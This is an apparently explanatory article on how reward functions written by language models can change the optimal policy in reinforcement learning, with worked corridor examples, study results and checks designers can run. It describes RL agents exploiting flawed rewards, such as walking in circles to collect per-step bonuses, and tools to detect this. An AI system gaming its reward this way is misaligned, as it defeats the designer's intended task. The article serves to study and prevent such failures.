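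Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error of this kind in a published method called dynamic potential-based advice. The method accepts any reward function as advice and learns matching potentials during training. Its inventors claimed that an agent whose potentials start at zero has nothing to add back, but the agent needs to add back the current potential, which changes as it learns. The original tests used only good advice, so they didn't show that bad advice could leave the agent with an inferior policy.

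### What the theorem means for replacement rewards

The theorem concerns agents that train on R + F. Most rewards that language models write replace R, so the theorem does not guarantee that they preserve the optimal policy. A replacement R' would preserve it if R' − R happened to be potential-based, with zero potential in all final states, but nothing in the prompts or the search makes this likely.

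Even a simple replacement reward that looks sensible can change the optimal policy. A reward of −1 for every step except the one into the goal did not change the best actions in the short corridor. But it does in a longer corridor where the agent starts three steps from the goal and a trapdoor in the first cell ends the episode. Under R, walking to the goal is worth 0.81 and taking the trapdoor is worth 0. Under the replacement, walking to the goal is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0 = −1.9 and taking the trapdoor is worth −1, so the agent takes the trapdoor. Similarly, a robot might learn to fall over immediately if it gets a negative reward for every step and a fall ends the episode.

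This replacement differs from R by −1 on every step, the same as potential-based shaping with Φ = 10 in every state (0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1). But this gives the goal and the trapdoor potentials of 10, and Grześ's rule requires final states to have a potential of 0. The replacement therefore rewards the agent for ending the episode early.

Generated programs more often create the opposite incentive. They typically reward the agent for every step it spends in a good state, such as having its gripper near an object or holding it, and don't penalize it for leaving that state. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step is worth up to 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. If success gives a single reward of 5 and ends the episode, the agent gets more reward by holding the object indefinitely than by finishing the task. If the episode continues after success and the agent receives 5 on every further step, success is worth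 more than holding. Whether the same line of code is harmful can therefore depend on what the simulator does when the agent succeeds.

A reward per step also does no harm when it is given for something that the finished task requires. In the cube-lifting reward that GPT-4 wrote for Xie and colleagues, the bonus for grasping does not conflict with the goal, because the robot has to keep holding the cube to succeed. The same bonus would conflict with the goal in a task where the robot has to put the cube down.

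With a replacement reward, fitness is the only link between the reward and what the designer wants. If Eureka's language model proposed the corridor reward with a bonus of 0.5, the agent trained on it would never finish, and the search would keep a different candidate. Such a test can be more useful than the theorem, because it also rejects a reward when the agent fails to learn its optimal policy, even if that policy is the right one. But the test covers only the behaviour that appeared in training and the qualities that the fitness measures, whereas the theorem covers all behaviour, provided that R describes what the designer wants.

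Some systems do add a generated reward to the task's own reward, R. The addition can still change the optimal policy, as the corridor with b = 0.5 shows. The optimal policy is guaranteed to stay the same only if the generated reward is potential-based.

### When a different optimum helps

A limited agent may never reach the optimal policy, so Singh and colleagues don't insist on preserving it. A single reward function normally both evaluates the agent's behaviour and guides it. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, separates these two jobs. A reward that is right for evaluation may guide a limited agent poorly.

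Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested which limits on an agent make it useful to give the agent a reward different from the designer's. Their agent was a simulated bird in a grid of nine cells, arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of another. The designer's reward was 1 for each worm eaten.

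In the first experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm was further away than that, none of the bird's plans led to a reward, so it moved at random. The researchers added a bonus for actions the bird hadn't taken recently, proportional to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action immediately earned no bonus, and repeating it after ten steps earned 0.9 times the maximum. For each planning depth, the researchers searched for the best balance between the bonus and the reward for eating.

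The bonus made no difference to a bird that could not plan, since it moved at random anyway. It also didn't help a bird that could plan eight or more steps ahead, which was enough to find the worm from anywhere. It helped birds between these extremes a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two additional steps of planning.

In the second experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but saw the worm only when it was in the same cell, and it did not remember where it had already looked. Converted from the published averages, the results were:

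| Agent | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.009 |
| Moving at random | 6.0 |
| Rewarded for eating and for novelty | 74.5 |
| Unlimited agent that tracks where it has looked | 115.3 |

The bird with only the designer's reward did far worse than one that moved at random, presumably because it kept acting on a model that could not predict where the worm was. The best reward in the search weighted eating at 0.147 and novelty at 0.989, so the full bonus for a new action was almost seven times the reward for a worm, although the designer cared only about worms.

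Limited planning alone is not a strong reason to give up potential-based shaping. In the corridor, a planner that looks one step ahead from s0 finds no reward in either direction. With Φ(s1) = 0.5, going right gives 0.45 and going left gives 0, so the planner goes right. From s1, reaching the goal gives 0.5 and turning back gives −0.5. The potential at the end of the planner's horizon is useful here, and Grześ accepts non-zero values there for planning, even though the potential must be zero at the end of a training episode. However, the designer has to know which states are promising, which a novelty bonus does not require.

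The problem in the second experiment is harder to solve with a potential. A bird that cannot see the worm or remember its search gets the same observation in a corridor it has just checked as in one it hasn't visited for a while. A potential based on that observation must give both situations the same value. The novelty bonus depends on the bird's history, so it supplies some of the memory the bird lacks. In a case like this, where the agent cannot solve the original problem, a reward that changes the optimal policy can be better than one that preserves it.

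These results give some support to systems like Eureka, which select rewards that suit a particular learner. But the advantage depends on both the reward and the learner. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited agent gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's own, and that the possible benefit shrinks as the agent's limits are relaxed.

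## How to tell whether a generated reward has changed the task

When an agent trained on a generated reward behaves badly, there are three possible causes. The reward may make the wrong behaviour optimal, the agent may not yet have learned the right behaviour even though it is optimal, or the agent may be scoring well on a fitness measure that is wrong. The remedy depends on the cause. Longer training helps in the second case, but in the first it may only make the agent better at exploiting the flawed reward.

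Comparing returns can often separate the first two causes. The designer records an attempt that does the task properly, by a person, a script or an earlier policy, and compares its discounted return under the generated reward with the trained agent's return from the same starting state. If the bad behaviour has the higher return, the reward is at fault. In the corridor with a bonus of 0.5 for entering s1, looping from s1 has a return of 2.37, while entering the goal from s1 has a return of only 1.

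If a good attempt at the task earns more of the generated reward than the agent's behaviour does, the agent has not found the best behaviour under that reward. The reward may still have changed the task, because an untried behaviour could earn even more than the good attempt.

| Cause | Typical evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The reward makes the wrong behaviour optimal | The bad policy earns more generated reward than a good attempt | Change the reward |
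| The agent has not learned the optimal behaviour | The good attempt earns more, and results vary between seeds or improve with longer training | Train longer or guide the agent better |
| The fitness measure is wrong | Fitness is high, but people who watch the agent reject its behaviour | Change the measure |

### A study of failed rewards

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, examined generated rewards mainly in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. The agent sees only part of the grid, and can turn, step forward and handle objects. In the DoorKey-8×8 task, it must find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Without shaping, it gets a reward only at the goal.

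Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a function that takes the task's reward at every step and returns the reward used for training. In the published examples, the function adds bonuses and penalties to the original reward. These additions are shaping rewards, but the method does not ensure that they are potential-based.

The researchers compared a single draft with a version that Haiku revised up to three times. Before each revision, they trained an agent for 500 episodes, and a set of fixed rules turned the results into warnings for Haiku. They then trained a new agent on the final reward for 3,000 episodes. They repeated everything with ten seeds and a new generated reward for each. The average success rates over the last 100 episodes were:

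| Task | No shaping | One draft | After diagnosis | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On the three remaining MiniGrid tasks, success stayed below 8% in every condition.

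On LavaGap and FourRooms, the agent did best without any added reward, and even the hand-written rewards didn't help. Results on LavaGap varied by about 20 percentage points between seeds, so the gap between 64.4% and 54.4% could be chance, but the drop to 38.2% with one draft is harder to dismiss. The harm is clearest on DoorKey-5×5, where the agent already succeeded almost every time without added rewards, so the lower average with one draft must come from those rewards. An unshaped agent is therefore a useful baseline, although it can't show whether a reward changed the optimal policy or only made it harder to learn.

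Wang and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in success came from the reward rather than from luck in training. They trained agents on five generated rewards, using the same five random seeds for each. On DoorKey-8×8, the choice of reward accounted for about 96% of the variation, with an uncertainty interval from 66% to 100%. A designer who sees a reward fail with every seed therefore has reason to suspect the reward, though it may just be hard to learn from and not have changed the task.

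By contrast, the choice of reward accounted for only about 7% of the variation on Hopper, a MuJoCo task in which a one-legged robot hops forward. This estimate is very uncertain. With the simulator's standard reward, the average return rose from 453 after 1,000 episodes to 882 after 1,600. None of the generated rewards came close to that, so the main problem was too little training.

### Why an agent walked in circles

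The researchers read the generated functions and found two common kinds of error. Some functions gave a reward at every step that outweighed the reward for finishing, an error they call reward flooding. Others misused the environment, for example by treating action 0 as a direction when it means "turn left". Less often, the bonuses were too small to have an effect.

In one case of flooding on DoorKey-8×8, the function added 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task in only about 5% of episodes. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the study, a reward of 0.02 on every step forever is worth

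0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.0.

Reaching the goal earns at most 1. A time limit hardly changes this comparison, because the agent earns more than 99% of the 2.0 in the first 500 steps.

An agent walking in circles earns nothing when it turns. In the smallest circle, which covers four cells, it alternates between stepping and turning. This is worth 0.02 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 1.0, which is roughly the most it could get from the goal. A larger circle with three steps per side is worth about 1.5, so the reward makes circling at least as good as finishing wherever there is room for a larger circle.

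A bonus ten times smaller would be worth at most 0.2, which is too little to make walking in circles optimal. But the agent might still circle for a long time, because without shaping it almost never reaches this goal and would have little reason to look for it. The behaviour would look the same on video, but it would happen because the agent had not yet learned the optimal policy.

Another first draft for the same task gave the agent 0.01 for every step it held the key. Holding the key forever would be worth up to 1.0, again as much as the goal. In the short trial, the agent succeeded 29% of the time. Haiku then removed this bonus and added a reward for reaching new parts of the grid, and the success rate rose to 67% in the next trial. After two more revisions and full training, it was 99%.

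### False alarms and matched prompts

The warnings came from simple thresholds. If the average shaped reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%, the system reported reward hacking. If both were below 0.1, it reported that the shaping was too weak.

The hacking rule can give a false warning while an agent is making progress. In one revision, Haiku raised the bonuses to 0.5 for milestones such as picking up the key. An agent that had learned to fetch the key and open the door, but had not yet reached the goal, could then trigger the warning.

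In a test with three seeds, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100% when Wang and colleagues switched off the hacking rule. They take this as a sign that the rule was raising false alarms. The evidence is weak, because success fell from 71% to 18% when they switched off a different rule, which could not have fired in such short trials. If success can drop 53 points after a change that could have no effect, a 29-point rise may also be chance. They also say the hacking rule gives some protection on UnlockPickup, but the agent succeeded there 21% of the time with the rule and 25% without it.

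The false alarms are much clearer on the two locomotion tasks, Hopper and HalfCheetah. These tasks have no success signal, so the recorded success rate was always zero, even when the return was around 2,000. The system reported reward hacking after every trial, and Haiku responded by removing useful parts of the reward. The researchers replaced the detection rule with one that checks for a falling or stagnant return, which stopped the false alarms but didn't reliably improve the results.

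The comparison between one draft and diagnosis also doesn't isolate the effect of diagnosis, because the prompt for revisions contained a general list of common mistakes that the prompt for the single draft lacked. When the researchers kept this list but removed the specific warnings, success was 87.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 70.7% on KeyCorridor. When they also removed the list and gave Haiku only the numerical results, success fell to 68.6% and 11.5%. Much of the benefit seems to come from telling the model in advance what to avoid.

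In a stricter test, the single draft and the revised version started from the same reward function, and both used a prompt with the list of mistakes and a full description of the environment. The researchers ran this test with three language models and ten seeds:

| Model | DoorKey-8×8, one draft | After diagnosis | KeyCorridor, one draft | After diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
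| Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but this doesn't prove that diagnosis is useless. On KeyCorridor, Opus 5 improved with four seeds and scored the same with the other six. With only four nonzero differences, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁴ = 0.125, which the correction for six comparisons raises to 0.75. This improvement therefore could not have reached significance.

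A small search without diagnosis tried two drafts, revised the better one twice using only the numerical results, and kept the best reward. With Haiku and the same number of queries and episodes, it averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor. Both averages were higher than with diagnosis, though the differences could be due to chance.

### When the score is wrong

Wang and colleagues could trust their success rate, because the agent either reaches the goal or doesn't. For more complicated behaviour, the measure may be wrong. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers looked for such cases by rating 257 videos of trained agents from BIRD's tests. They judged how fully each agent had done the task and, for most videos, how natural its behaviour looked.

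The table gives the rank correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmark's score, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It also gives the average score and rating, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Collection | Correlation | Average score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
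| HumanoidBench | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The low correlations on Assistax and HumanoidBench probably have different explanations. On Assistax, people gave higher marks than the benchmark. The robot's arm seemed to be in the right place, but the video often didn't show whether the tool was touching the patient, so the benchmark's lower score may be right in these cases. On HumanoidBench, people gave lower marks than the benchmark, because its reward function rewarded being upright and moving forward even when people didn't regard the behaviour as walking or crawling.

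Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies reached more than 75% of the reference reward, which is supplied with the benchmark. The raters judged all nine unnatural, but this is not very surprising, since 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench were the lowest possible. The sample also covers only two tasks, and both raters helped write the paper.

Stronger evidence comes from two hand-scripted policies, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the best trained policies. Because neither policy was trained, the fault must lie in the reference reward. Designers can test any fitness measure in the same way, by scripting a behaviour they would reject and checking its score.

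Videos alone are not enough either. On Assistax, a policy for scratching an itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. A designer has to record the contact force to catch this reliably. Using a vision-language model to rate policies doesn't remove the difficulty. In BIRD's tests, the model's ratings were furthest from the benchmark scores for the best policies, so it was least reliable at telling good from very good behaviour.

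### Log the original reward separately

If the task has an original reward R, the training program should record it at every step, even when the agent trains on a different reward. Knox and colleagues recommend defining R and the shaping reward separately and reporting the return under each. BIRD's program similarly pauses each training run up to 20 times to record the benchmark score and the returns under the generated and reference rewards.

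If the returns under the generated reward and the original reward rise together, the added reward is probably helping. If the return under the generated reward keeps rising while the original one falls, the agent is probably collecting the added reward at the expense of the task. Recording each term of the reward, the length of each episode and the reason it ended also helps. For example, a rising reward for holding an object, together with ever longer episodes, would suggest that the agent is holding the object instead of finishing the task.

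A sparse original reward is hard to interpret early in training because it stays at zero until the agent first succeeds, whether the agent is collecting bonuses in a loop or is halfway to the goal. The designer has to wait for a success or look at the agent's behaviour.

### Compare paths between the same states

A designer can test whether a shaping reward F is potential-based without knowing the potential Φ. Over a path of N steps, the discounted total of a potential-based F is γ^N Φ(last state) − Φ(first state), regardless of the states in between. So if two paths have the same length, first state and last state but different discounted totals of F, then F is not potential-based.

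In the corridor, the agent can get from s0 to s1 in three steps by walking into the wall twice and then going right, or by going right, left and right again. With a bonus of 0.2 for entering s1, the agent earns a discounted total of 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.162 on the first path and 0.2 + 0.162 = 0.362 on the second. A potential-based bonus would give both paths the same total because they have the same start, end and length, so this bonus is not potential-based. For comparison, a potential of 0.5 in s1 and 0 elsewhere gives 0.3645 on both paths.

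This test misses mistakes at the end of an episode. A penalty of 1 on every step passes because all paths of equal length get the same total, but it made the agent in the longer corridor jump through the trapdoor. The designer should also compare complete episodes. If all final states have zero potential, as they should, every complete episode from the same start has a shaping total of −Φ(first state), regardless of its length. With the penalty, walking three steps to the goal totals −2.71 and taking the trapdoor totals −1, so the penalty fails.

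Neither test requires training. The designer can feed recorded or invented sequences of states into the reward program and add up the results. If a reward R' replaces R, the designer adds up R' − R instead. The states must include everything the reward depends on, such as whether the agent has already received a one-time bonus.

Most generated rewards will fail this test. A penalty for large movements is enough to make a reward fail, because two paths between the same states can involve different movements. Like the bonus of 0.2, a reward that fails may still leave the optimal policy unchanged. A reward that passes on a few paths may fail on others.

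### Solve a small version exactly

For a small task, a computer can calculate the optimal policies and show whether a reward that failed the path test does any harm. Value iteration, a standard method, starts with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to all states until the values stop changing. At γ = 0.99, each round reduces the largest possible error by 1%, so about 760 rounds reduce an error of 2 to 0.001. This takes very little time for a grid with a few thousand states.

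The designer computes the optimal policies under the task reward R and under the generated reward, then compares the best actions in each state. The generated reward hasn't changed the task if every policy that is optimal under it is also optimal under R. The two sets of optimal policies may still differ, because the generated reward can favour one of several equally good solutions. If a policy is optimal under the generated reward but not under R, the designer can calculate its return under R.

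The small version should have the same discount factor and the same rules for ending an episode as the real task. Its size can also affect the result. Suppose an agent can earn 0.005 per step by staying at its starting point. At γ = 0.99, staying forever is worth 0.5. A goal worth 1 that takes ten steps to reach is worth 0.91 at the start, so the agent should go there. If the goal takes 100 steps to reach, it is worth only 0.37, and the agent should stay. The per-step reward changes the optimal policy only in the larger grid, so the designer should solve several sizes and check how the difference between the value of reaching the goal and the value of staying changes as the grid grows.

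For a robot with many joints, the designer can only solve a rough model, such as one with the states "far from the cube", "near the cube", "holding the cube" and "finished". This model can still show that holding the cube forever earns more reward than finishing.

### Measure the distance to the original reward

For larger tasks, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC, short for equivalent-policy invariant comparison. It measures the distance between two reward functions without training a policy. EPIC first removes any potential-based shaping by converting each reward into a standard form:

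C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')].

Here A is a random action, S and S' are random states, and E is the average over them. If R contains the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s), the first term in the brackets contributes −γΦ(s') and the second contributes +Φ(s), which together cancel the shaping. The remaining potentials cancel on average because S and S' come from the same distribution. The last term in the brackets is the same for every transition. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) points out that this term can be dropped in practice, because adding a constant doesn't affect the next step.

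That step calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The EPIC distance between two rewards is 0 if they are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number, adding a constant or adding potential-based shaping doesn't change the distance. EPIC is therefore a pseudometric, meaning that two numerically different rewards can have a distance of zero (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025).

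A large EPIC distance doesn't prove that the optimal policy has changed, because EPIC compares rewards over all sampled transitions, while the optimal policy depends only on which actions are best. Consider a task with a single decision between three actions, which earn 1, 0.9 and 0 under the original reward and 1, 0 and 0.9 under the generated one. The first action is best in both cases, but the other two swap values, so the correlation is −0.34 and the distance is 0.82, more than for two uncorrelated rewards.

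A small distance is more informative, but the best action can still differ. If three actions earn 1, 0.99 and 0 under one reward and 0.99, 1 and 0 under the other, the best action changes although the distance is only 0.009. The agent loses just 0.01 as a result. Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance bounds such losses, so when the distance is close to zero, the loss is small.

However, this limit depends on the overall size of the reward, including its values for impossible transitions. EPIC pairs states at random, so its sample may include a cube that jumps across the table in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that rewards learned from data give inaccurate values for such cases. If two rewards assign the same large values to impossible transitions, those values can hide differences between the rewards on possible ones. *STARC* (2023),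 which proposes alternative distance measures, proves that no measure built like EPIC can rule this out in general.

BIRD offers a practical test, which measures the distance between generated and reference rewards on transitions from competent policies. On Meta-World, the average distance was about 0.2 for three of the four methods and 0.3 for the fourth, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Five rounds of revision didn't bring the generated rewards closer to the reference. Across the 40 combinations of method and task, the distance clearly fell in one and rose in ten.

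The distance also had almost no correlation with the trained agents' performance (−0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo). Gleave and colleagues had found that it predicted performance, but for rewards learned to imitate the original. A reward written by a language model may be quite different from the original and still train an agent to solve the task. A large EPIC distance is therefore a reason to examine a reward more closely rather than reject it.

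### Check how the reward ranks behaviour

Sometimes there is no original reward to compare with, but people can still say which of two attempts is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned such judgements into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of recorded attempts, or trajectories. The designer then calculates each attempt's discounted return under the generated reward and checks every pair that the person compared. The coefficient is

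(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for full agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, more than staying parked, though most people would rather leave the car parked. The reward puts this pair in the wrong order and the other five possible pairs in the right order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

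The score alone doesn't show how serious the disagreement is, so the designer should also look at the individual pairs. Here, a single pair in the wrong order means that the agent would accept a high risk of crashing. The coefficient also can't reveal a loophole that none of the attempts uses. For a generated reward, it therefore makes sense to include some deliberately bad attempts, such as standing still, walking in a circle, ending the episode early or holding an object without using it.

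Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if the attempts in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states. The proof assumes the interaction never ends, so recordings that stop partway can cause errors. Because the coefficient uses discounted returns, it can catch the long failed attempts that pass CARD's check of the average reward per step.

In the first user study, 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning chose between pairs of reward functions for a version of the hunger-and-thirst task. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% when they saw both the coefficient and a chart of the rankings. Their perceived workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.19 with only the reward functions, 1.96 with the coefficient, and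 1.83 with the coefficient and the chart.

These results for the coefficient come from favourable conditions. The "expert" ranking of 12 attempts came from the task's own performance measure, so it had none of the inconsistencies of human judgement, and participants didn't have to spend time producing it.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested the coefficient on a harder task. Another 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, based on one researcher's preferences between pairs of videos. Everyone could see the return of each attempt, but only six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards reached the landing pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but with so few people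 its size is very uncertain. The six who saw the coefficient reported a 30% lower workload, but they still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for the others.

### Eight sanity checks

The remaining checks require only reading the reward function and thinking about the task. Knox and colleagues developed them for autonomous driving, but they also apply to other tasks. Failing any of the first four shows that the reward has a problem, while failing any of the last four suggests that it might.

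| | What to look for | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewards for how to do the task instead of for its outcome, without a safe shaping method | Separate the shaping from the true reward, make it safe or remove it |
| 2 | Attempts that people agree are better but that earn less | Change the reward to match their judgement |
| 3 | Risks that pay off under the reward but that people would not accept | Change the reward to match an acceptable level of risk |
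| 4 | Bad behaviour that trained agents repeat because it earns reward | Remove the reward for it |
| 5 | Outcomes that matter but are missing from the reward | Add them |
| 6 | Several terms that measure the same outcome | Remove the duplication |
| 7 | A reward tuned by trial and error to improve the agent's performance | Tune only a separate shaping reward, or improve how the reward measures outcomes |
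| 8 | A missing description of the reward, the discount factor, the time step or the rules for ending an episode | Write out the full problem |

The third check uses what Knox and colleagues call an indifference point. For the self-driving car, this is the crash probability p at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

10(1 − p) − 50p = 0, so p = 1/6.

The agent would therefore drive rather than stay parked even if it crashed on almost one trip in six. To make it drive only if it crashed on fewer than one trip in 1,000, the designer would have to change the crash reward from −50 to −9,990. Few people would guess that number from reading the program, and a language model may write "−50 for a collision" without calculating it.

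Many rewards written by experts fail the first check. Of the 19 driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 clearly rewarded the agent for a particular way of driving. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage the car from moving away from a pedestrian who behaves unpredictably. Generated rewards with terms for approaching and grasping an object fail this check too. Any search that revises rewards to raise fitness fails the seventh check by design, so the designer should test the final reward with new seeds, a longer training run and, if possible, a different learning algorithm.

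## Guiding the agent without changing the optimum

A generated reward that changes the optimal policy may still contain useful advice. A designer can use the advice as a potential, give the agent bonuses and later subtract them, fade the advice out during training, or put it into the agent's Q-values. All these methods also train on the original reward R and preserve its optimum, so they need a program that computes R, and R must describe what the designer wants. R could be a success test, but it would be hard to write a program that computes a person's opinion of a video.

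### Asking for a potential

A language model can write the same kind of program as before, but the training code uses the program's output as a potential Φ(s) instead of a reward. Suppose the program returns 1 whenever a robot is holding an object. Used as a reward with γ = 0.99, this output makes holding the object forever worth 100. Used as a potential, it gives the agent 0.99 for grasping the object, −0.01 for each further step of holding it and −1 for letting go. After the grasp, holding the object forever and dropping it at once both add −1 in total, so the shaping gives the agent no reason to keep holding it. Penalties for large movements don't fit into a potential that depends only on the state, so they belong in R if they matter.

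Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge*, wanted potentials that would help with many tasks in one environment, so they didn't tell the language model what the task was. An exploring agent first recorded its experience, and a captioning program turned the recordings into text. The researchers then obtained potentials in three ways:

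- The model wrote a function of the current observation and the last few observations and actions. It revised the function over 20 rounds, after seeing the values that the function gave to sample recordings.
- The model compared pairs of five-step recordings, and a small network learned a potential from its choices.
- The model suggested goals for each recording. During training, the system looked up the three most similar recordings and measured how well the agent's recent behaviour matched their goals. The best match was the potential.

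In the coding version, Zhang and colleagues prompted for a function named `compute_reward` because they thought language models would understand this better. Only the training code treated the function's output as a potential.

The tests included grid worlds up to 30 cells wide, where the agent had to go to a particular kind of object. All three versions generally learned faster than four methods that reward exploration. They also helped when the target was a key or a purple object, although the recordings came from tasks that had no such targets. When the agent had to visit two objects in sequence, the other methods hardly ever succeeded.

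GPT-4 queries cost about $18 for the code version, $90 for the preference version and $54 for the goal version, and the potentials could be reused for other tasks. The code version was the least stable on new types of task, and its performance fell the most with a weaker language model. The goal version took 25 hours to train on one task, compared with less than seven for the other two versions, because it had to compare texts throughout training.

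These potentials can depend on recent history as well as the present state. The optimal policy stays the same as long as that history is already fixed when the agent chooses an action, because every action's return then drops by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues' derivation assumes an endless episode, so for tasks that end, the final potential also has to be zero. Their experiments show that the model's knowledge sped up learning. They didn't test the same outputs as plain bonuses, so the results don't show how much harm the potential-based form prevented.

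### A potential that changes during training

A potential learned from old recordings may be poor in states that the agent reaches only later. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, therefore keep updating it. Their system, VLM-PBRS, repeatedly picks pairs of images from the agent's experience and asks a vision-language model which is closer to a goal described in a short text. A network learns a score r(s) from the answers, using the same preference formula as Motif, and the potential is

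Φ(s) = 0.9 / (1 + e^(−r(s))),

except in final states, where it is zero.

The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1, so the agent gets at least 0.1 for the last step if reaching the goal ends the episode. A larger potential would also preserve the optimal policy, but the agent might get a negative reward for reaching the goal, which would make it harder to learn that the goal is good.

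Changing the potential might seem to break the cancellation behind the theorem. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that it doesn't, provided that the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t),

where t and t' are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s'. Suppose the agent enters s1 in the corridor when Φ(s1) is 0.5, and so receives 0.45. While it is there, an update raises the potential to 0.8. When the agent leaves, the program must subtract the old 0.5. Subtracting 0.8 would penalise the agent by an extra 0.3 just because the update came at that moment.

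Müller and Kudenko's algorithm learns from stored experience, so they recompute all the stored shaping rewards after each update. The agent then always learns from data shaped by a single potential, so the ordinary theorem applies to those data.

They tested the system on four Meta-World tasks and three in a simulated kitchen, with five training runs per method. The agent learned faster with the system than with the sparse reward alone on all seven tasks, though only slightly on two of them. Learning was slower and less reliable in the kitchen than on the Meta-World tasks with better results. On a button-pressing task, the agent also learned faster with the system than with the benchmark's hand-written dense reward, which isn't potential-based.

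Müller and Kudenko compared their potential with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the learned score directly as a reward, by adding that reward to R. It helped about as much as their potential in opening a window and a microwave, but it interfered with learning to press a button, turn on a burner and flip a light switch. Similar advice helped on those three tasks when it was used as a potential.

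The researchers used small models that fit on one graphics card, and their advice wasn't very accurate. The labels matched the true order of progress between 48% and 75% of the time, while always choosing the same image would have scored 49.5%. On the Meta-World tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whatever the order. In two tasks, opening a door and opening a drawer, its labels were no better than always choosing the same image, and the potential helped only slightly.

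To test the effect of worse advice, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a simulated labeller whose accuracy they could set. They did 20 training runs per setting on the door task. Clear gains began at 60% accuracy. Below 50%, the agent tended to start more slowly than with the sparse reward, because the potential led it away from the goal. Even when every label was wrong, the agent eventually learned the task and did better over the whole of training than with the sparse reward alone. The researchers suspect that the potential made the agent explore more.

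That lucky side effect may not occur in other tasks. In a harder task, a wrong potential could keep the agent away from the goal until the training budget runs out, even though the right policy would still be optimal.

### Paying back a bonus

Some bonuses, such as those for novelty, are hard to write as a potential because they depend on everything the agent has done. An agent given a novelty bonus for seeing things it can't predict may also get stuck in front of a screen that shows random images. The usual remedy is to reduce the bonus until the bad behaviour stops, but this also weakens the guidance and generally doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

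Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, start from the fact that any bonus already looks like potential-based shaping, except at the end of the episode. Let F_t be the bonus at step t and U_t the discounted sum of all bonuses from that step on. Then U_t = F_t + γU_{t+1}, or

F_t = U_t − γU_{t+1}.

This is the potential-based form with Φ_t = −U_t. But U_t depends on what the agent does next, so different actions can lose different amounts.

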